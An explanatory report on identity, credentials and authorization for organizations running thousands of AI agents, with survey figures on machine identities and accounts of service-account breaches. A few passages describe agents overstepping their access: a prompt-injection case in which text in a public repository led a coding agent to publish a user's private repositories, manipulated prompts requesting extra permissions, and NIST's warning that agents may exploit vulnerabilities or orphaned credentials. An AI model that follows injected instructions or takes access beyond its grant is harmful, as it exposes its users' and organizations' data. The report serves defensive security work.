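# Identity and access control for organizations that run thousands of AI agents

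## What does it take for an AI agent to be identified and authorized?

Identity and access management (IAM) is the set of systems and rules an organization uses to decide who or what may use its resources, such as databases, files, payment systems and accounts with outside services. Organizations built most of it for employees, who log in with passwords and phones, and for ordinary programs, which log in with keys that a developer has set up. An AI agent fits neither group well. It is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human supervision. A tool is any operation the model can call, such as searching a database or sending an email. An organization's fleet is all the agents it runs, which may number in the thousands.

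The standards for this are still unsettled. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and asked the public what it should cover. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract of a conference talk, puts the number of formal responses at over 600. In November 2026 the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments and offered a summary of the replies, but no finished practice guide. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity center, and "SI", for Super Intelligence, is the page's current term for AI.)

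### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent where a refund is, and the agent needs to read that customer's record. The steps that follow are adapted from an invoice example in the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026). The coalition is an industry body, and contributors to the document work at IBM, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and other companies, several of which sell identity or security products. The document's advice that every agent needs registration and monitoring suits their business, but its account of the mechanics is conventional.

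The shop registers the agent before the agent makes any requests. Registration gives the agent an *identity*, which is a unique name in a directory, with attributes such as the agent's version, risk tier and human owner. The identity establishes which agent it is, but not what it is allowed to do.

The platform that runs the agent then issues it a *credential*, which the agent presents as proof of its identity. The simplest kind is an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, points out that such a key does not prove identity, since any person or program that obtains it can use it. A better credential pairs a token with a private key that the agent never sends. The agent signs each request with the private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. Credentials can last from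 minutes to years.

The support agent now sends its request and credential to a gateway, a server between the agent and the customer database. The gateway first *authenticates* the agent by checking the credential's signature and expiry time to establish which agent sent the request.

*Authorization*, the decision about what that agent may do, is a separate step. A policy engine, a program that compares requests with written rules, makes this decision. The Coalition for Secure AI lists four factors for a rule: the principal (whoever is asking), the action, the resource and the conditions. In its sample rule, an invoice agent may submit a payment if it is acting for an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. A rule for the support agent might let it read a customer's record if that customer has an open case.

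In this example, the conditions set most of the limits on the agent's access. The agent holds an *entitlement*, one permission that belongs to one identity, to read the customer database. Without conditions, that entitlement covers every customer the shop has ever had. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that a network rule that lets an agent reach the payments system does not limit which payments it makes. The details that matter are usually inside the request, in the recipient, the amount or the class of record.

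The rule allows the request, and the database returns the record, ideally without fields the agent doesn't need, such as a card number. This permission covers only reading the record. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, stress that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. Sending the record to an outside translation service requires a new decision, as does giving it to a second agent for review. Zhou and Zhang also distinguish a task grant, in which a user gives an agent part of their own authority, from an approval, in which a person confirms one sensitive operation. A large refund might require an approval, and having a refund tool available does not authorize the agent to use it.

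Finally, the gateway writes an entry in the *audit log*, the stored record of which identity did what, when and under whose authority. The gateway logs refusals too. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that each entry name the agent and the person it acts for, the resource and action, the decision and its reason, and the version of the policy in force. The entry should also carry a correlation ID, a label shared by all the events in one workflow. The policy version matters because rules change, and an investigator who asks in June why the agent could read a record in March needs to see the rule that applied in March.

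### Least privilege

If the shop's rule had been far looser, the request would still have gone through and nobody would have noticed. *Least privilege* means that an identity holds only the permissions its work needs, and organizations rarely achieve it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant on GitHub, the site where programmers keep code in repositories. If the user logs the assistant in with the older, broad kind of access token, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and they work in every repository the user can access. If the user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools in that repository.

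Excess permissions are dangerous because agents read text that strangers wrote. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of a malicious instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve another repository. A single set of permissions that covers all these tasks will often give the agent more access than any one of them needs.

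The obvious remedy is to give an agent a new set of permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces that ideal to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975 and gives one reason companies assigned permissions by job role instead: nobody could reset a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, though, so software can work out the permissions from that text when it assigns the task.

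*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) is more cautious about methods of this kind. Translating a request into exact permissions can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may include requests for more access than the user intended. The second problem is hard to dismiss because the permissions are calculated from text that an attacker may have influenced. The limit must also cover which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool at all, what arguments the call contains, how much data comes back, and what authority a sub-agent receives.

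### Agents, employees and ordinary software

Identity systems for employees rely on the personnel department. When a person joins, changes jobs or leaves, somebody opens, alters or closes an account. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* notes that agents have no such lifecycle. A developer can start one in seconds without a hiring process, and no formal departure prompts anyone to close its account when its work ends. The common shortcut is to lend the agent an employee's credentials, but then nobody can tell from the logs which of the two took an action.

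Unlike an employee, an AI agent can be copied. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) observes that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. Because model weights (the numbers that training produces) are easy to copy, only a tie to particular hardware can guarantee that an instance is unique. An agent's instructions, tools and credentials can also all change between when it registers and when it acts, whereas a person's fingerprint stays the same. Even if nothing changes, the same input can produce different outputs. An agent also has no legal personhood, so a person or an organization has to answer for what it does.

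An AI agent differs from ordinary software because it chooses its steps at run time. Ordinary software also starts in seconds and runs in many copies, and companies have managed its accounts for decades. Zhou and Zhang write that in a conventional system, the code fixes which component calls which, so an engineer can read off the databases that a payroll program needs. A support agent decides its steps as it works, so nobody can fully list its needs beforehand. It may open the customer's record, find that the refund went to a closed card, and only then need the payments ledger. On another day, the same question might lead it to the shipping records.

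NIST warns that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths" toward a goal, and that even an agent with strictly limited access may gain more by exploiting a vulnerability or using an orphaned credential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) ranks an agent as riskier than a service account, the unattended login that companies create for a program, partly because an agent acts on inputs its developer never saw and can hand work to other agents.

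The instructions themselves are looser as well. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts the click of a button, which is a clear and auditable sign of what the user wants, with a long email thread that a user forwards along with an instruction. The agent has to infer from the thread how much authority the user meant to give. (WorkOS, a company that sells login software, supported the paper's completion.)

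Authentication is therefore better developed than authorization. Systems such as SPIFFE already give each running program a short-lived identity that other programs can verify, and Otsuka and colleagues rate that technology as ready for production. They caution that it verifies a process's identity but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable at deployment.

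Specialists disagree about how far existing identity systems can be extended to agents. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that extending the infrastructure built for people is inadequate and that agents need a design from first principles. The Coalition for Secure AI advises companies to extend their existing directories, token servers and policy engines rather than build a separate stack for agents, and NIST likewise treats today's standards as the foundation. These positions are closer than they sound, because Otsuka and colleagues' survey of standards finds the worst gaps where authority passes through several agents in turn, and finds that a single hand-over from a person to an agent works well. South also finds existing methods adequate when an agent works inside one organization while its user waits. An agent that reads its own company's customer records is close to that easy case.

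### Template, instance and task

The word *agent* can mean several things that access control has to distinguish. An *agent template* is the configured design, which consists of the model, instructions and tools. An *agent instance* is one running copy of that design. A *task* is one job that someone gives an agent, and it usually takes many tool calls. In the shop, the support template is a set of files, its fifty-seventh instance is a process on a server, and the refund inquiry is the task that instance is working on at 9:10.

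Otsuka and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions, but they also separate out the underlying model, which many templates may share. In their scheme, an agent card describes the configuration and identifies the template. A certificate that the infrastructure issues to one running process identifies the instance. The task carries a grant that can be traced back to a person or an organization.

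Distinguishing the template, the instance and the task matters most when something goes wrong. A fault in the instructions affects every copy, so the shop has to withdraw the template, whereas a stolen certificate compromises only one instance. When the customer's case closes, the task's access to the record should end, but the instance and the template can stay as they are. If a log names only the template, nobody can tell from it which copy acted.

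Published guidance on agent identity is not always careful. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a short-lived identity for each agent in its opening summary and, a few pages later, a persistent one that lasts for the agent's entire lifecycle. These recommendations can both be right if the persistent identity belongs to the template, or to an instance that runs for months, and only the credentials are short-lived. In the same document, the Coalition tells companies to eliminate shared accounts but also describes a pattern in which a "crew" of collaborating agents shares a single service account.

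### An example fleet

The fleet in the table is hypothetical and serves only to illustrate the arithmetic. In the table, "agent" means a running instance. A protected resource is something with its own access rules, such as a database or an application. External credentials are keys and tokens for outside services, such as a payment processor.

| Quantity | Assumption | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
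| Agents | 40 templates, on average 100 instances each | 4,000 |
| Protected resources | – | 200 |
| Entitlements | 10 per agent | 40,000 |
| External credentials | 6 per agent | 24,000 |
| Tasks | 50 per agent per day | 200,000 a day |
| Tool calls | 40 per task | 8 million a day |

Spread evenly over the day, 8 million calls come to about 93 a second. In a real fleet, calls would cluster in working hours, some templates would have a thousand instances and others one, and many instances would run for only minutes.

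Access control works at this size only if both the servers and the people who set and review permissions can keep up. The servers that issue credentials, check rules and store logs must handle every call without slowing the agents down or skipping checks. People must decide that the support template may read customer records, notice a year later that it no longer needs to, and respond when an agent asks for approval. If one tool call in a thousand led to such a request, the example fleet would produce 8,000 requests a day. South expects manual authorization to become untenable as agents multiply, and NIST describes consent fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they click "allow" by reflex. Faster servers don't help with human review, since a policy engine can answer every request in a millisecond while enforcing rules that nobody has read since they were added.

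## How many agents and machine identities do organizations have?

Nobody has counted the world's AI agents. Most published figures are for a wider group, *non-human identities* (NHIs), which includes any account, key, token or certificate that belongs to software rather than a person. Security companies also call these machine identities. Different articles give ratios of about 45, 80 or 144 NHIs for every human, and all three numbers come from companies that sell products for managing NHIs.

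### Where the ratios come from

CyberArk's *Massive Growth of Digital Identities Is Driving Rise in Cybersecurity Debt* (2022) reported 45 machine identities per human. Its *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) reported 82, which is rounded to "80 to 1". CyberArk sells identity security software, and for both reports the polling firm Vanson Bourne surveyed people who make security decisions. Entro Security, which sells software that scans customers' systems for non-human identities (NHIs), reported a ratio of 144 to 1 in *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025). The sample was 27 million NHIs, according to *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* by Entro's director of product marketing (Cabra, 2025). The newest figure, 109 to 1, is from Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), which continues CyberArk's survey under the same name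 and with the same pollster.

| Publisher | Period | Machine identities per human | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberArk | 2022 | 45 | Survey of 1,750 decision makers in 12 countries |
| CyberArk | 2025 | 82 | Survey of 2,600 decision makers at organizations with 500 or more employees |
| Cabra (Entro) | First half of 2025 | 144 | Scan of 27 million identities in customers' systems |
| Palo Alto Networks | March–April 2026 | 109 | Survey of 2,930 decision makers |

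The surveys measure what managers believe. About 86% of Palo Alto Networks' respondents were executives or senior managers, and probably few of them could look up how many keys and certificates their company holds. In CyberArk's 2022 survey, the Australian average was 15 to 1, a third of the worldwide figure. The ratio may really have been that much lower in Australia, but so wide a gap could also come from respondents guessing.

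Entro's scan is better evidence, since software did the counting. But it covers only Entro's customers, as Cabra acknowledges, and a company with unusually many machine identities has more reason to buy a product that manages them. The sample may also be small. If 144 is the total number of machine identities divided by the total number of people, 27 million identities correspond to about 190,000 people, fewer than Microsoft employs. SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* calls the figure an average, so it could instead be the mean of each customer's ratio, which a few heavily automated companies could pull upward.

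Entro's growth figures are also odd. Its ratio of machine identities to humans rose 56% in a year, from 92 to 144, while the number of machine identities rose 44%. If both figures describe the same companies, the number of humans there must have fallen by about 8%. It seems likelier that Entro scanned a different set of customers, in which case some of the reported growth comes from that change.

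### What counts as one identity

The highest of the three popular ratios is about three times the lowest. Those two are three years apart, but differences in what people counted could alone produce a gap that large. Palo Alto Networks counts service accounts, secrets, certificates, tokens, workload identities (identities for running programs) and AI agents. According to *Entro for Non-Human Identities*, Entro Security's product puts every service account, token and API key into one inventory. A payroll program with one account, two keys and a certificate could therefore count as one identity or as four.

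The human side of the ratio is defined just as loosely. CyberArk's 2022 respondents estimated that the average employee had more than 30 accounts outside the company's shared login system. Counting those accounts instead of people would turn the ratio of 45 to 1 into roughly 1.5 to 1.

In the 2026 survey, 79 of the 109 machine identities per human are AI agents, which leaves 30 of every other kind. A year earlier the total was 82. Taken literally, ordinary machine identities per person fell by more than half in a year when companies expected them to multiply. Respondents may have relabelled old automation as agents, or they may have had no good way to answer. Vanson Bourne's *2025 Identity Security Landscape* (2025) describes keeping the survey's scope comparable from year to year, which would normally make the trend more reliable than any single year's figure, but here the trend is also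 hard to believe.

The surveys support the claim that machine identities far outnumber employees in most large companies, and Entro's scan is consistent with it. None of these studies gives a reliable estimate of how many identities organizations have, which would require one definition of an identity and either a full count or a random sample of organizations.

The example fleet shows how much the definition matters. Suppose that the shop which runs it has 1,000 employees.

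| What the shop counts | Number | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 40 | 0.04 |
| Running instances | 4,000 | 4 |
| Instances and their external credentials | 28,000 | 28 |
| Tasks in one day, if each gets its own token | 200,000 | 200 |

Every row describes the same fleet on the same day, and which row to use depends on the control. A person who approves designs has 40 to review, while the server that issues certificates to running copies has to handle 4,000, and far more if the copies restart often. An organization that issues a new token for each task, which is good practice, will appear to have a much worse identity problem than one whose agents all share a single old key.

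### Fleets that companies have disclosed

Microsoft has published the most detail about its own agents. It also sells Agent 365, a product for managing agents, at $15 per user per month. Around the product's launch in November 2025, Microsoft said it had more than 100,000 agents internally. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, it could see more than 500,000 by March 2026. Some of the increase may be existing agents that Agent 365 found.

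The half million may not all be agents, either. Microsoft (2026) listed "500k+ Enabled M365 apps & agents" as a single figure in slides for a conference that April, beside about 200,000 employees. That is 2.5 apps and agents per employee, or 1.6 per person if the company's 105,000 vendor staff are included. The March announcement put output at about 65,000 responses a day, so even if each response came from a different agent, roughly 87% of the half million produced nothing on an average day.

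Cowork became Microsoft's most widely used agent within weeks. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that it had 58,000 active users. Cowork counts as one agent in an inventory, as does an idle leave-policy agent that somebody built in March and forgot. But Cowork may be running in thousands of sessions at once, each with a different employee's files.

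These numbers make the survey's 79 agents per human look doubtful. At that rate Microsoft would have almost 16 million agents, about 30 times its own count. Yet Microsoft builds and sells agents and encourages its staff to make their own, so one would expect its ratio to be well above the average company's.

McKinsey, the consulting firm, has disclosed a smaller number of agents. IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that its chief executive, Bob Sternfels, said on a podcast that the firm had 20,000 agents, and then at a trade show in January 2026 that it had closer to 25,000, alongside 40,000 human staff. A spokesperson confirmed the higher number. Sternfels included the agents in the firm's total "staff", which suggests that McKinsey counts designs or assistants with a lasting role rather than every running copy. McKinsey advises other companies on adopting AI, so, like Microsoft, it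 benefits from reporting a large number.

Smaller companies publish less, but Microsoft's March announcement allows a rough estimate. In two months of preview, tens of millions of agents appeared in the Agent 365 registry, and tens of thousands of customers were adopting the product, which averages roughly a thousand agents per customer. These are early adopters, and a few very large customers could account for most of the agents, but a fleet of 4,000 is not extraordinary.

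A fleet can also be large for only a few days. Suppose a laboratory starts 10,000 agents on one research problem, two and a half times as many as in the example fleet, and shuts them all down when they finish four days later. A company that took inventory every quarter would probably never record a fleet like that.

Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice on managing agents, published the best-known forecast. It predicts that the average company in the global Fortune 500 will use more than 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. Gartner did not define "agent" or describe its method in the announcement. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's disclosure, because Microsoft is one of those 500 companies and its 100,000 agents alone would bring the mean to 200. Gartner may have meant a typical company, or counted only agents that an IT department had formally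 deployed.

The number of agents would have to grow more than twentyfold every year to get from 15 to 150,000 in three years. Palo Alto Networks' respondents expected their agents to increase by 85% over the next 12 months, and at that pace 15 agents would become about 95 in three years. Still, 150,000 is less than a third of the number Microsoft already reports. Many large companies could reach Gartner's 2028 figure if it includes every small assistant employees build.

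### How the number gets out of hand

Microsoft lets employees in any role build agents inside their office software. *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026), a guide from Microsoft's IT department, sorts the tools by risk. Employees can use the simplest tools, in SharePoint (Microsoft's document-sharing system) and Agent Builder, to make agents that only retrieve information. The full version of Copilot Studio, also open to all roles, produces agents that complete tasks and connect to outside services. Developers have further tools that automate whole workflows. A personnel manager can now build in an afternoon what would once have required a software project, a budget and approval. IT departments used to learn about new programs through those steps.

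Other agents run on laptops. Microsoft warns that these can read files, run code and act for the user without touching any company-managed cloud service. If an agent uses the employee's own login, the company's directory has no record of it. Banning agents doesn't reliably solve this. Gartner expects employees who can't do their work with approved tools to turn to unapproved ones, which it calls shadow AI.

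Agents can also create other agents. Palo Alto Networks describes agents that increasingly direct others built for a single task. If each task in the example fleet led to two helpers, the fleet would produce 400,000 short-lived agents a day. No employee would have decided to create any particular one, so it would be hard to say who made it.

Some machine identities are never removed. Cabra reports that 7.5% of the machine identities Entro found in cloud systems were between five and ten years old, while the median employee stays in a job for 3.9 years. Presumably, many of those identities were set up by people who have since left. Most are older kinds of software account, since very few AI agents existed five years ago, but agents log in with the same kinds of keys and tokens. One of Palo Alto Networks' respondents wrote that login credentials often stay active "for years after a project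 has been completed". Attackers have broken into companies through forgotten accounts like these.

There is less survey evidence about missing owners than there are warnings about them. The comments in Palo Alto Networks' report show that security staff recognize the problem, but not how common it is. Gartner's announcement reports more broadly that only 13% of organizations think they have the right governance for agents. That figure measures confidence, and an organization can be confident in its governance without knowing about all of its agents.

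### Discovery and the central registry

The usual remedy is a registry, a central list with a record for every agent. Gartner recommends one. Microsoft's Agent 365 is an example, although most public information about it comes from Microsoft.

The registry starts by connecting to the platforms where people build agents and copying the information each platform holds about them. This includes each agent's owner, platform, place of publication, intended users and lifecycle stage, according to Redmond Channel Partner, and its data sources, custom actions and permissions, according to Microsoft. For agents on another company's cloud, an administrator sets up a connection, and the registry copies the list from there. Microsoft introduced this as a preview for Amazon's and Google's clouds. Agents on laptops need a different method because no platform holds a list of them. Security software on the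 organization's Windows computers checks for signs of particular products, beginning with OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's machine.

Microsoft's IT staff then clean up the list. They check the records for accuracy, settle discrepancies with the teams that make each platform, and look for duplicates, unused agents and agents whose owner has left.

Every agent needs somebody responsible for it. According to the April slides, Microsoft generally requires each agent to have two owners, at least one of them a full-time employee, and deletes agents that don't comply. Having two owners makes it less likely that one resignation will leave an agent without an owner. Because the requirement varies with risk, Microsoft doesn't insist on an owner for the simplest agents, which have no files and can't take actions, though it still deletes orphans. An agent that belongs to a group exists only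 while the group does, and when an employee leaves, Microsoft deletes that person's private Copilot Studio workspace along with the agents in it. This matters for a large fleet because one decision about a group or workspace determines whether every agent inside it is kept or deleted.

Finally, administrators can block the agents they have found, delete them or give them new owners. Microsoft's *Agent 365* describes rules that do some of this automatically, such as expiring inactive agents. Microsoft considers manual review impractical at its size, so it ranks agents by their permissions, connections and use, and its staff start with the riskiest. In April, the slides still listed the rules for some types of agent as "TBD" and described current monitoring as having "partial blind spots".

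A registry can list only the agents its connections reach. It will miss agents that run on an unsupported cloud or an employee's private computer, or that come from a product the scanner doesn't recognize. The gap may be wider for Agent 365. *Agent Sprawl Is the New Site Sprawl*, a practitioner's blog post on 365 Community, says that Agent 365 covers only a company's default environment, which everyone shares, and not the separate environments that teams create. But the post recommends a rival product for those environments, and Redmond Channel Partner describes much broader coverage, so a buyer should test what Agent 365 covers before relying on either account.

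Even a complete list of agent designs would not show how many copies are running or how many helpers they start. A name in the owner field also doesn't prove that anyone understands the agent, since even two listed owners may have inherited it in a reorganization without knowing what it does.

Deleting an agent from the registry also does not by itself cancel the keys it held with outside companies. The example fleet has 24,000 external credentials, and each keeps working until it expires or someone revokes it at the service that issued it.

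## What did service accounts teach about unattended credentials?

Companies have run service accounts for decades, long enough to learn what goes wrong when software logs in unattended. The most useful evidence comes from break-ins that the victims or their investigators later described in detail. Attackers used credentials that belonged to software to gain or extend access at Cloudflare in 2023, at Microsoft that winter, and at customers of an AI chat agent in 2025.

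### Cloudflare, 2023

Cloudflare carries and protects internet traffic for other companies' websites. In October 2023 an attacker broke into Okta, which handles employee logins for Cloudflare and many other companies, and obtained Cloudflare credentials. Cloudflare set out to rotate them all, replacing them so that the stolen copies would stop working. Cloudflare wrote at the time that its responders had quickly identified the "complete scope of compromise".

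Cloudflare had missed four credentials. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, gives the total number of credentials only as "thousands". One of the four was a token that let an outside service, Moveworks, reach Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. The other three were service accounts. One belonged to the planning tool Smartsheet and had administrator rights over the bug tracker, one could read source code, and one gave access to a cloud environment that held no customer data. Cloudflare had left all four in place because it mistakenly believed they were unused.

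The attacker began trying the credentials on November 14, 27 days after the Okta breach, and was inside the wiki and bug tracker a day later. The attacker used the Smartsheet account to create a second account that looked like an ordinary employee's, as a way back in if Cloudflare closed the first. The attacker then used the Smartsheet account's administrator rights to install remote-control software on the server, and over the next day viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories. On November 23 the attacker added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group, which set off an automatic alert within two minutes. The security team closed the account 35 minutes after the alert, and the attacker was last active the next morning. Cloudflare found no sign that the attacker had reached customer data, and CrowdStrike, a security firm it hired, found nothing that Cloudflare had missed.

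Cloudflare lacked a reliable record of which programs used each credential. It also should have treated its belief that the four credentials were unused as a reason to revoke them. Revoking them would have broken nothing if they were unused, and otherwise a failed connection would have revealed the mistake within days.

After removing the attacker, Cloudflare rotated all of its production credentials, more than 5,000, separated its test systems from the rest, and examined 4,893 machines. The work occupied much of its technical staff until January 5. The four credentials missed earlier were part of a different rotation, so four in 5,000 is not a failure rate. Even a rotation that replaced 99.9% of the example fleet's 24,000 external credentials would leave 24 that a thief could still use.

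### Microsoft, 2023–24

On January 12, 2024, Microsoft detected an intrusion by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The intrusion had begun in November 2023, according to Wiz's *Midnight Blizzard attack on Microsoft corporate environment*.

Microsoft (2024) traced the break-in to an account in an old test tenant, a separate area of its cloud once used for trials. The attackers guessed the account's password, and the account did not require a second proof of identity, such as a phone. They then found an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to give their own new applications a role that allows access to employees' mailboxes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024) reports that they got into the email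 of some of Microsoft's senior leaders.

A second login factor would probably have stopped the password guess. The application's access was the larger failure, because without it the attackers would have been stuck in a test area with little worth stealing. A second factor could not have protected the application itself, because a program can't respond to a prompt on a phone. Microsoft did not explain why a test application had such access, or who was supposed to be responsible for it.

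The repairs Microsoft described are uneven. It said that if the same team set up that tenant today, its current policies would require a second factor. For applications, it mostly gave customers advice. It told them to list the privileges of every identity and look hardest at identities that are unknown or no longer in use. It also advised removing permission to read everybody's mail from applications that no longer need it, and limiting those that do need mail to particular mailboxes.

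### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its maker, Salesloft, connects it to each customer's other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records and support cases. The connections use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program access to another without sharing a password. The program receives a token instead, and Salesloft held these tokens for its customers.

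An attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to notices on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker copied code, then moved to Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker exported customers' Salesforce data from August 8 to at least August 18 and searched it for more passwords and keys. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens. On August 28, Google's investigators confirmed that the attacker had also used stolen tokens for a separate email connection to access a few Google accounts, and they told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

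Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. The number that lost data in the theft could be lower.

Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, reported that the attacker first logged in to its Salesforce system on August 12 and copied the text of its support cases on August 17 in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the breach on August 23, three days after Salesloft had revoked the tokens. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. Customers are not supposed to put keys in support requests, but some do while trying to fix a problem.

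By these accounts, the attack did not involve the chat agent's model. The attacker did not have to trick it, because the tokens worked for anyone who held them, from any computer. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a published list of IP addresses, so a customer that accepted Drift's token only from those addresses would have kept the attacker out.

How the attacker first got in is less clear. CyberScoop noted that September that Salesloft had not explained the GitHub break-in or why the tokens were in that cloud environment. In a later summary, investigators at Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, wrote that the attacker used GitHub personal access tokens, which let a program act as the tokens' owner. They did not say where the attacker got them.

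Salesloft took Drift offline from September 5 to 16, replaced its credentials, stopped using personal access tokens, shortened login sessions and cut privileges. It could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves at each outside service. Cloudflare now rotates secrets weekly for services connected to its Salesforce system. The attacker needed only five days in that system, so weekly rotation might have interrupted the theft or come too late, depending on when it fell.

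### Why old credentials keep working

Cloudflare's four credentials still worked four weeks after the Okta breach, and Drift's stolen tokens worked until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) measures how often leaked credentials stay usable for years. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets and manages machine identities. It scans public code on GitHub for keys and passwords, and in 2025 it found 28.65 million new ones, 34% more than in 2024.

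In January 2026, GitGuardian also retested leaked credentials it had confirmed were working in 2022. Just over 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. At that pace, half of the remaining credentials would stop working in about eight years. GitGuardian doesn't say how many credentials it retested. Public GitHub also includes student projects and abandoned experiments, whose owners have little reason to revoke leaked credentials, so the share may be lower for credentials that a company cares about.

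Private systems have old keys too. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, the share of user accounts on Amazon's cloud with an access key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Datadog sells cloud monitoring and security products, but a key's age is simple to measure.

GitGuardian says teams don't replace keys because they fear breaking something, since the same key ends up in build systems, several code repositories and other companies' tools. This is plausible, but there is better evidence for inattention. In joint research with Google, GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organizations about leaked private keys, and fewer than 10% replied. Cloudflare skipped four credentials because it mistakenly thought nothing depended on them. A list of what uses each credential would show a fearful team what a replacement could break, and would have shown Cloudflare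 that Smartsheet was still connected.

Such a list is hard to keep because secrets get copied. In late 2025, malicious software (Shai-Hulud 2) collected secrets from thousands of computers. GitGuardian analyzed those taken from 6,943 machines, most of which were automated build servers rather than developers' laptops. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked, and each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. GitGuardian's report gives the share of machines with more than ten secrets as about 30%, but its website gives 44%. The counts in the website's chart add up to 6,943 and give 44%, so the lower figure looks like an error.

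Missing owners are harder to measure. Veza, which sells software for reviewing permissions, puts dormant accounts at 38% and orphaned identities at 8%. Veza also reports 17 machine identities per human, while other vendors report 45 to 144. Veza therefore probably counts identities differently, and its percentages may not apply to the other vendors' customers.

Excess permission is the cause that did most to enlarge the damage at Microsoft, and several vendors have tried to measure it.

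- Veza's release says that 0.01% of machine identities hold 80% of all cloud permissions. The dataset has more than 230 billion permissions, according to Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory*.
- Tenable (2026), which sells cloud security software, found unused or unrotated keys on high-risk identities at 65% of organizations. It also found that 18% had over-privileged identities that AI services can take on instantly.
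- NHI Mgmt Group, which advises companies on machine identities, cites a figure of 92% for sensitive cloud permissions that nobody uses.

Veza's figure is the most useful of these because it suggests that a company could review most of its cloud permissions by examining one machine identity in 10,000. But it counts permission to read a log the same as permission to delete a database. Tenable's 65% is less informative than it seems, since one forgotten key is enough to put a large company in that group. Readers need to know what sample the 92% is based on before they can rely on it.

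### Are agents repeating the same mistakes?

In an August 2026 post for NIST, which draws on public comments the agency collected, Fisher and Galluzzo argue that early agent deployments have the same problems that have troubled identity systems for decades. Employees lend agents their own logins. Developers give agents permanent keys because that is the quickest way to get a demonstration working, and leave the keys in plain text in configuration files and logs. Many teams run agents that exist for minutes but give them credentials that last longer. Others run an agent inside an employee's account on a laptop, where it can do everything the employee can. Fisher and Galluzzo would use existing standards to give each agent its own identity, with narrow permissions that expire.

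GitGuardian's data support the point about permanent keys. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect AI models to tools, and each connection has a configuration file. In 2025, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in these files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 worked when it found them. The setup guides for some popular tools show users how to put the key directly in the file.

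Coding agents have leaked keys as well. GitGuardian found that commits (saved changes to code) made with Anthropic's Claude Code leaked secrets at a peak rate of 31 per 1,000 commits in August 2025, about 2.4 times the rate for people working alone. By December the rate had fallen to 13, about the same as theirs. GitGuardian's headline figure for the whole year, that 3.2% of these commits leaked a key, can't be right if the monthly rates are, because it is higher than even the August peak. The drop in the monthly rate suggests that better models or tools can reduce the problem, and a person still decides whether to publish the code.

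Several readers replied to the NIST post that good identity practice is necessary but not enough. One wrote that a company can know every identity and approve every permission, and still lose track of whether an agent is doing what somebody authorized, because the agent may since have switched tools, found another data source or passed the work on. Another wrote that permissions control what an agent can reach, "but not what the agent does with the permission". David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies proposed checking each consequential action against the agent's authority before it happens. A commenter from Hushmesh, a security company, called for a new cryptographic foundation, because an agent that works with other companies' agents has to trust whoever runs their servers and manages their keys.

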